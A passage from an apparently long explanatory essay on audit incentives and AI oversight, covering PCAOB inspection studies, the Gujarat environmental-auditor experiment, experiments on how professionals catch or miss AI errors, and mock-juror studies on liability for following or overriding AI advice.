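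Chen, Moul and Reffett (2025), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?*, studied 34,559 yearly audits from 2005 to 2019. Audits were better where the risk of lawsuits was higher and where inspectors had found more faults. But the link with lawsuit risk was weaker for auditors under heavier pressure from inspectors. Chen and colleagues suggest the reason may be that inspections are constant while lawsuits are remote. These are statistical associations, so other differences between the auditors could explain part of them.

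### What inspection changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which replaced a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it publishes reports on them. Its effect is hard to measure because the Act changed many other things at once, so researchers have looked at auditors that inspectors reached late or could not reach at all.

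*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) comes closest to isolating the effect of inspections on audits themselves. It compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups had not differed before inspections began, and the effect appeared whether or not the auditor's own country had a regulator.

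In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after inspections began. They measured how far a share price moved over three days when a company's profit differed from analysts' forecasts, because investors should react more strongly to a figure they believe. The reaction grew by almost 20%, so a surprise that would have moved the price by 1% before inspections would move it by nearly 1.2% afterwards.

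The PCAOB inspected the large American auditors first, and Gipper and colleagues compared their clients with companies that had foreign auditors. Small auditors' first inspections were spread over three years, so the study compared clients of those already inspected with clients of those still waiting. In both comparisons, investors reacted more strongly when the auditor had been inspected. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to reassure investors anyway. It was larger among companies exempt from the Act's rules on auditing financial controls, so those rules are an unlikely cause. But the study measures investors' confidence, which may be misplaced. Two of its three authors had held roles at the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an adviser.

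Inspection may also improve audits that the inspectors don't review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that audits in 55 countries improved after the auditor's first inspection, even for clients without an American listing. Evidence on other countries' regulators is weaker. Vanstraelen (2026), in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, found some improvement over 20 years, but the result depended on how the study measured quality and made the comparison.

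Auditors seem to care most about the public report. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* describes a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who thought auditors responded in order to avoid public criticism and penalties. Some also thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about doing better audits. The inspectors were judging the effect of their own work.

An auditor who can guess which files will be inspected can pass inspection by being careful only with those. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that large firms' own inspections are often predictable and that staff concentrate their effort on the audits their firm will inspect. The PCAOB's choices of which audits to inspect are also fairly predictable. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* predicts them from public information and finds that the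 board relies heavily on obvious warning signs, such as a change of auditor or corrected accounts.

Inspectors can also come under pressure. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), PCAOB inspectors found in 2022 and 2023 that the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

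The post suggests that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to drop findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms may really have improved, perhaps with new technology, though the PCAOB has not published an explanation. The fall in the number of faults found is hard to interpret because both the auditors and the inspectors may have changed.

### The Gujarat experiment

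After all of these reforms, companies still chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system in the Indian state of Gujarat in which companies did neither. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an environmental auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

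As safeguards, the regulator could cancel the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half stayed under the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

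- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

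Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported readings just under the limit for most plants. Such readings were easy to make up and would attract less attention than very low ones.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
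| Particle readings that the colleges placed there | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of passes, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The main result, in the last row, is that false "pass" readings fell by about 80%, although the auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

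The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

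### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. But nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This rules out the explanations that the new system just attracted more honest auditors or that having more money made firms honest everywhere.

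The size of the payments also suggests that money alone wasn't enough to make auditors report accurately. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, but doing the work that auditors had been skipping cost about 26,000. An auditor who took the higher fee and invented the readings would have made more money than one who did the work. Even in the second year, moving from the least accurate quarter to the more accurate half added only 17,500 rupees. These are averages, and the work cost some auditors less. But many auditors probably took the measurements because they feared losing future work or their certificate after a re-check.

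When the bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old one. This suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, although its timing was not random and readings under the new system were already higher without it. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if colleges had recently re-checked another of the auditors' clients.

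The changes probably also depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would gain more from a reputation for leniency than from a good result in a re-check. An auditor whom nobody re-checks can keep a generous fee without doing the work, and even a randomly assigned auditor will skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. The re-checks seem the most likely to be essential, but nobody has tested them alone.

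### Whether it would work for large audit firms

A new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also think firms in a market with few competitors have more reason to protect their reputations, but given recent American history, they doubt that this is enough without a regulator. In 2002, three former heads of the SEC argued before Congress for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

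Another difficulty is that four firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. A regulator in Gujarat could strike off a dishonest auditor and use one of dozens of others, but closing one of the Big Four would leave only three. The threat of being struck off, which probably mattered most in Gujarat, would be hard for a Big Four firm to believe.

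A chimney is also easier to check than a set of accounts. An engineer can measure the smoke again ten days later, but a second audit could cost as much as the first and end in a disagreement about judgement, as with Bloom's leases. Re-checks would suit audit questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a customer owes the amount recorded.

The Gujarat auditors' false readings were common, but a good AI tool's errors are rare, so re-checks will seldom find one. Suppose someone re-checks one in five reports by the valuer from the earlier example, whose tool returns a wrong price in 1.4% of valuations. If the valuer never checks the tool's prices, the re-checker will find about one wrong price in every 360 valuations. Each error found would then have to cost the valuer about £51,000 for the £100 check to save it money, the same as when lenders trace one error in five.

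But if the re-checker asks whether the valuer looked up the sales, a skipped check is discovered one time in five. A penalty of just over £500 is then enough to make the check worthwhile. The penalty would have to apply to skipping the check, whether or not the price turned out to be wrong, and the valuer would need to keep evidence of the check that is hard to fake.

### AI in audits now

In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first guidance on AI and a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The six are the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). The review, *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), found that all six test whether a tool works and gives reliable results before staff use it, but only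 two record the tool's limitations in the approval documents. The others said they explain the limitations in training and guidance.

The firms were much weaker at following up. They were still working out how to measure whether the tools improved their audits and how to adapt their approval process to the particular risks of AI. *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025), a news report reprinted by caalley, quotes the FRC's finding that there was "no formal monitoring" to measure the tools' effect on audit quality.

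The review covers all automated tools, including ordinary data analysis that firms have used for years. It examined the firms' procedures rather than their audits, so it isn't evidence that AI has made audits worse. But a firm that doesn't monitor a tool's results after release may not notice if the tool starts to miss more errors. It also can't tell which of the tool's outputs are worth staff time.

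In 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI, which writes text, and on AI agents. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the guidance covers three risks: the tool's output may be deficient, staff may misuse the tool, or the audit firm's method may break auditing standards. The FRC leaves auditors to use their judgement in choosing safeguards. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* says the worked examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test whether a company recorded its revenue correctly.

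The rules on who signs have not changed, and the FRC has in effect adopted the view that whoever signs should answer for the work. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* says that the human auditor always has ultimate responsibility. According to RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*, the firm and the partner in charge of the audit both remain fully responsible for its quality.

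Suppose a partner signs an audit report after reading an AI summary of the company's board minutes, and the summary leaves out a discussion of a large lawsuit. The partner is responsible, but nothing in the summary would have shown the omission. An inspector could find it by reading the minutes, just as the colleges in Gujarat took their own measurements instead of reading the auditors' reports.

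## Whether professionals catch AI errors when it pays them to

Inspections give the audit partner a reason to read the board minutes, but the partner still has to notice that the AI left out the lawsuit. The example of the £100 check simply assumed that a valuer who looks up the sales catches 70% of the errors. Experiments on people who work with AI show when such assumptions are safe.

A wrong price can get past a valuer in three ways. The valuer may never look up the sale, may look it up and miss the mistake, or may find the mistake and sign anyway because the borrower wants the loan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between monitoring an AI system, detecting its errors and intervening. A penalty changes what people want to do, so it should affect whether valuers look up the sale and whether they act on a mistake more than whether they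 notice one.

### Not looking

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua reported a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 résumés and decided whether to interview the applicant for a job that needed maths. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were right. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table covers the last 32 résumés, after a practice round, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

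| The recruiter's tool | Time per résumé | Followed the AI | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| AI that is almost always right | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 38% less time on each résumé than recruiters with the 75% tool, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the mediocre tool may have made people work harder. That explanation fits the data at least as well as the idea that the good tool made people lazy. The number of sections recruiters opened in each résumé hardly differed.

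This experiment is thin evidence that better AI can lead to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap in right decisions could easily be chance. The 75% group also scored higher, 7.4 to 7.2, on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but that result is borderline. Experienced recruiters produced most of the difference.

Later work with a stronger AI and many more people found a smaller loss of effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, last revised August 2026) had 2,000 Americans judge online whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, paying them 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20. For some statements, participants also saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely the statement was to be true. They used an outside source for 63% of statements with the estimate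 and 69% without it. Time per statement fell from 48 to 45 seconds when they saw the estimate.

The loss of effort depended on the AI's confidence. In an earlier round with 1,501 people, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as equally likely to be true or false. This did little damage overall. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI's estimate to 72.3% with it, and the quality of people's own information clearly fell only for statements that the AI confidently rated as false.

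Neither experiment varied the pay, so they can't show what a stronger incentive would do. *When Thinking Pays Off* describes an experiment that did vary it. The 180 online participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, but solving an image does. Under the payoff rule, the bonus for solving an image correctly should offset that difference. It should equal the amount that would compensate the person for the effort, divided by their chance of being right. If 2p would compensate for the effort and the person is right two times in three, the bonus should be 3p. One group could earn a flat bonus of this kind on every image, and another could earn a larger bonus only on images where the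 AI was unsure. The maximum payout was £1.80 for everyone.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving an image correctly | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI is unsure |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
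| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted. The flat bonus also made the results slightly worse, because it paid people for appearing to work independently. Some participants who gave the same answer as the AI had probably worked it out themselves, but others said they agreed with the AI and clicked "solve" for the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the images where human judgement was most useful, but by only one point overall. It also made the task more tiring, and people finished fewer images.

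The participants were members of the public earning pennies, with no threat of a lawsuit, and the AI was an image classifier of a type that long predates today's models. But the results suggest that money can get people to check an AI's output, and that paying for signs of checking will produce those signs whether or not people check. A valuation firm that gave its juniors £5 for every price they marked as "independently confirmed" would probably get many confirmations that repeat the AI's figure. Targeting bonuses at likely errors requires an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its errors. If a tool reported an invented sale with high confidence, checking that sale would not earn a bonus.

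Some changes to the task may reduce over-reliance on AI without extra pay. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people stop and think while they review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Among 214 participants, a prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel harder. Combining several prompts may have been useless or even harmful.

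### Looking and not seeing

Professionals can check an AI's answer carefully and still miss its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries exam-style questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources. They had to rate whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

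In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in 8 of 23. In the other 15, the physician had read the sources and was persuaded by them to give up a correct answer.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which wrong answers came with convincing sources, so those questions may have been harder. This part of the study also used Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind the current leaders. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but those that remained might be no easier to spot.

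One proposal is that developers should attach a source to every claim, and sources did help the physicians on average. The AI was right 93% of the time on questions where most raters thought a source supported it, compared with 66% on the others. But a passage in a medical textbook seldom settles what is wrong with one patient the way a land registry entry settles what a house sold for. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues found biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the AI showed visually how it had reached its answer.

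The most alarming figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The ratings didn't come from a real AI, and a product that was wrong on 30% of scans after a perfect start would be unusual.

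Professionals have done much better with real tools that make errors less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI for reading lung tissue, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In only 12 of these, a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the responses from an AI called AMIE. The cardiologists overseeing AMIE identified most of them, and the two together made fewer errors. Many of AMIE's errors were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and a specialist who knows the patient's file has a good chance of noticing those.

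Penalties can do little about an error that a careful person cannot see. Suppose the valuer's £100 check catches only 35% of wrong prices, about the rate at which the physicians resisted a wrong answer that seemed to have support. At an error rate of 1.4%, the check prevents an expected £245 of loss, compared with £490 if it caught 70%. A valuer with a 20% chance of having to compensate the lender would skip it. A valuer who always had to compensate the lender would make the check, but the lender's expected loss before compensation would fall only from £700 to £455, compared with £210 for the 70% check.

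Penalties may still help indirectly by changing what the firm does before anyone checks the AI's work. A firm that expects to pay for missed errors has a reason to buy tools whose mistakes are easier to find and to assign more experienced people. Experience reduced the harm in the mammogram study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a breast imaging simulation, more training cut the odds of making an error by following the AI by about 90%. The simulation used written case descriptions and about 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

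### Seeing and not acting

AI can also find the error, and then the professional has to trust its output over someone else's judgment. Commerford and colleagues tested this in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* with 170 Big Four audit seniors, who had about four years' experience on average. The seniors worked on the audit of an imaginary bank that had set aside too little for bad loans. The bank had estimated the value of its collateral with two property price indices. The audit firm's analysis added a third, the least optimistic, and suggested that the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million.

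Commerford and colleagues gave all the seniors the same analysis, but told half that it came from the firm's valuation specialists and half that it came from the firm's AI system. They also told some seniors that the bank had made its own estimate by applying market data in fixed steps, and others that the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement.

Audit seniors discounted the AI's analysis only when the bank's method looked systematic. In that case, those given the AI's analysis proposed an average correction of $11.2 million, compared with $19.8 million for those given the specialists' analysis. When the bank relied on its loan officers, the source made no clear difference ($19.9 million with the AI and $22.1 million with the specialists). The bank was equally free to pick favourable inputs in both cases.

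The main result holds only when the sample excludes the 18 seniors who misremembered how the bank had made its estimate. Also, only 4% of the seniors had ever used an AI system on an audit, and auditors who use these tools every week may trust them more.

Penalties should work fairly well on professionals who notice a problem and stay quiet, because the warning is usually in the file, where an inspector or a claimant's lawyer can find it. The committee at Moody's that knew about the bug in its model clearly could have acted. The audit seniors are a harder case. They rated the AI and the human specialists as about equally credible, but gave the AI's evidence less influence on the correction. If they did not know they were discounting it, a threat of punishment would do little to stop them. Requiring auditors to explain in writing why they rejected part of a contrary estimate might do more.

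Sometimes people see a problem but have no way to act on it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, each with six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or blocked all but four, two or one, and every participant could also reject all the available actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

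Participants felt less morally responsible for the crash only if the AI had left them a single option. With two options they felt as responsible as with six. Very few rejected every option, even though they could. Those with one option did not hold the developer more responsible in turn, so some of the felt responsibility was lost. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding a choice that isn't a real one.

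The participants were not professionals and had nothing at stake, and the experiment measured how they felt rather than how hard they tried. It still supports penalising firms rather than their junior staff, because a junior valuer whose software offers only an "approve" button is in much the same position as the participants who had only one option.

### Trusting AI too much and too little

The same professionals can both follow wrong advice and ignore right advice. In the dermatology study, physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 64% of the time, and those who started with a right answer resisted the AI's wrong one 65% of the time. They therefore rejected about a third of the correct advice and accepted about a third of the wrong advice. An experiment that measured only one of these errors would miss that physicians trusted the AI too much in some cases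 and too little in others.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters show the same mixture of too much trust and too little. Those whose AI was 85% accurate looked at résumés more quickly than those whose AI was 75% accurate, which seems like too much trust. But they were right 74% of the time, and would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong overruled it in about 15% of cases. People can spend less time on the evidence and still overrule the AI on instinct.

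Agarwal and colleagues found something similar among their fact-checkers. When participants called a statement definitely true, it was false 16% of the time, and when they called one definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Those who had not used an outside source were especially overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

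Radiologists seem to have the opposite problem. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues estimated that they gave an AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but judged the accuracy of their own readings about correctly. The fact-checkers gave the AI about 80% of the weight it deserved. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a guess based on two studies with different tasks, but it would help explain the results of a 2024 trial of 50 physicians described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without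 it.

The AI's role also affects which mistake is more common. Tired or hurried people tend to accept too much when the AI drafts the work, because doing nothing means accepting its answer. When it raises an objection, as in the bank audit, doing nothing means ignoring it. Staff at a valuation firm could make both mistakes, passing on wrong prices from an AI's draft and dismissing valid warnings from an AI that screens finished reports.

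Evidence from ordinary work with real patients is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a referral chatbot in which a classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This counts against wholesale copying, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors physicians caught.

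Better AI changes which of the two mistakes does more harm. Agarwal and colleagues reran their calculations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which with web access classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. They assumed that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. If people saw those estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's alone. The best arrangement would leave about 14% of statements to people and be less than half a percentage point more accurate than the AI alone.

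A valuer who changes the AI's figure because $440,000 feels high may well make the valuation worse, but there is little risk of that if the reason for the change is a different price in the land registry.

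## How juries judge professionals who follow or override AI

A valuer who overrules the AI on a hunch takes a legal risk as well as a practical one. If the valuer's figure turns out to be wrong, the lender's lawyer can point out that the AI had it right. Professionals who fear lawsuits learn to do what courts reward, so it matters whether courts reward careful work or agreement with the AI. Few AI cases have reached a verdict, so researchers ask *mock jurors*, people who read about an invented lawsuit and say who should win.

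### A missed brain bleed

In 2025 the journal NEJM AI published an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues with 1,334 American adults. Each read one of five versions, chosen at random, of a story in which a patient or the patient's family was suing a radiologist for missing something on a scan. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in the story 652 people read, and cancer in the one the other 682 read. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

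| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was clearly weaker when the AI had found the bleed, and the gap between 72.9% and 56.3% is unlikely to be due to chance. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the defence benefited little unless jurors learned how rarely the AI misses one.

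Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI as well as those who had agreed with it, though less in the cancer case. Bernstein suspects people think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A defence lawyer would want jurors to hear that half of the AI's alarms are false.

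### Reading the scan twice

The team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI also affects how participants judge the case. All 282 participants read about a case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the patient was then given a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it both before and after. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, notes that the 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when the radiologist had no AI.

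Both radiologists gave the same wrong answer, so jurors were rewarding how the second one had worked. They may have valued the extra effort, or that the radiologist had formed a view before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate the two, and they would take a hospital's radiologists different amounts of time. Bernstein accepts in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a second reading takes more time. A radiologist who notes an opinion before opening the AI's result and then looks only at the disputed area might need much less.

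The participants also took it as fact that the first reading had happened, but in a real case the patient's lawyer would ask for proof. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that no one knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

### The AI's advice against the usual treatment

Doctors and AI can also disagree about treatment, and the law has traditionally protected doctors who choose the treatments other doctors use. One legal analysis, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions the doctor would have made anyway. A doctor who chose an unusual treatment because an AI recommended it would be taking a legal risk.

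Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested that advice on American adults, 1,356 of whom passed the comprehension checks. In their story, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

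Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints. The table sorts the average ratings by the dose the patient received. (The 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint in the paper.)

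| Dose the patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points whichever dose they gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7. Rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose did not protect doctors any better than accepting the advice, contrary to what the legal analysis would suggest. In the 2023 survey of Americans, the two effects were smaller, at about 0.4 and 0.3 points. Public opinion may have changed, but the second survey also used a different panel and slightly different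 wording.

German doctors were the most lenient judges. They rated a colleague who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice as highly as one who gave the standard dose on its advice, so expert witnesses may be no more suspicious of AI advice than jurors are.

### Auditors and their software

Jurors reacted in much the same way to auditors' software in a 2002 experiment. Lowe and colleagues asked actual jurors about an imaginary lawsuit over a failed audit in which the auditor could use a *decision aid*, a tool that recommends a judgement. If the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible than one who had not used it, and an auditor who followed it less responsible, even though its recommendation was wrong. If the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference.

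Jurors seem to judge auditors more harshly when AI does part of their job. Audit software can examine every transaction a client makes, and it often flags far more exceptions than staff can investigate. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI picked which exceptions to follow up than when members of the audit team did. Negligence ratings were highest when AI made the choice and the profession had no standard for using such software. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a 2022 conference paper, reports a similar result for audit procedures in general, with a larger effect for complex tasks.

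But technology can help auditors too. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023) summarises research in which auditors had told investors that the client's financial controls were sound. Jurors thought auditors who had tested a sample of transactions were more negligent than those who had used advanced data analysis.

Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts on audit firm liability?*, ran two experiments on how jurors judge audit firms that were careless about appearing independent of their client. Jurors held this carelessness against the firm less when AI had carried out the procedures, because they still saw the auditor as objective. But the people who choose the software's settings and act on its results still have fees to protect. ABN Amro, for example, got its AAA rating by supplying the volatility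 figure that went into S&P's model. An audit firm with a real conflict of interest might therefore reduce its legal risk by buying software, without addressing the conflict.

These results are compatible if jurors want a person to make the judgement and a reliable tool to agree with that judgement. No experiment has tested this directly, and several of the findings come from short summaries of studies that used different tools and tasks.

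### When jurors blame the AI itself

A juror may also decide that the AI is partly to blame, although it can't be sued. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for AI accidents between the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI a share of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

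One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, they assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In the valuation example, a lender assigned 25% of the blame would recover $16,500. It would recover $19,800 if its share had stayed at 10% and the AI's 15% had all gone to the company.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. That figure assumes the company ought to take the whole share, so it also counts jurors who simply scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Only 26 answers moved more blame to the victim or user than scaling would. Some of those may just be people answering differently the second time, since no comparison group repeated the task without the explanation. The cases involved harms such as a leaked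 manuscript and deleted business data, not professional advice, so it is uncertain how much of the blame would fall on a valuer.

### The incentive to copy the AI

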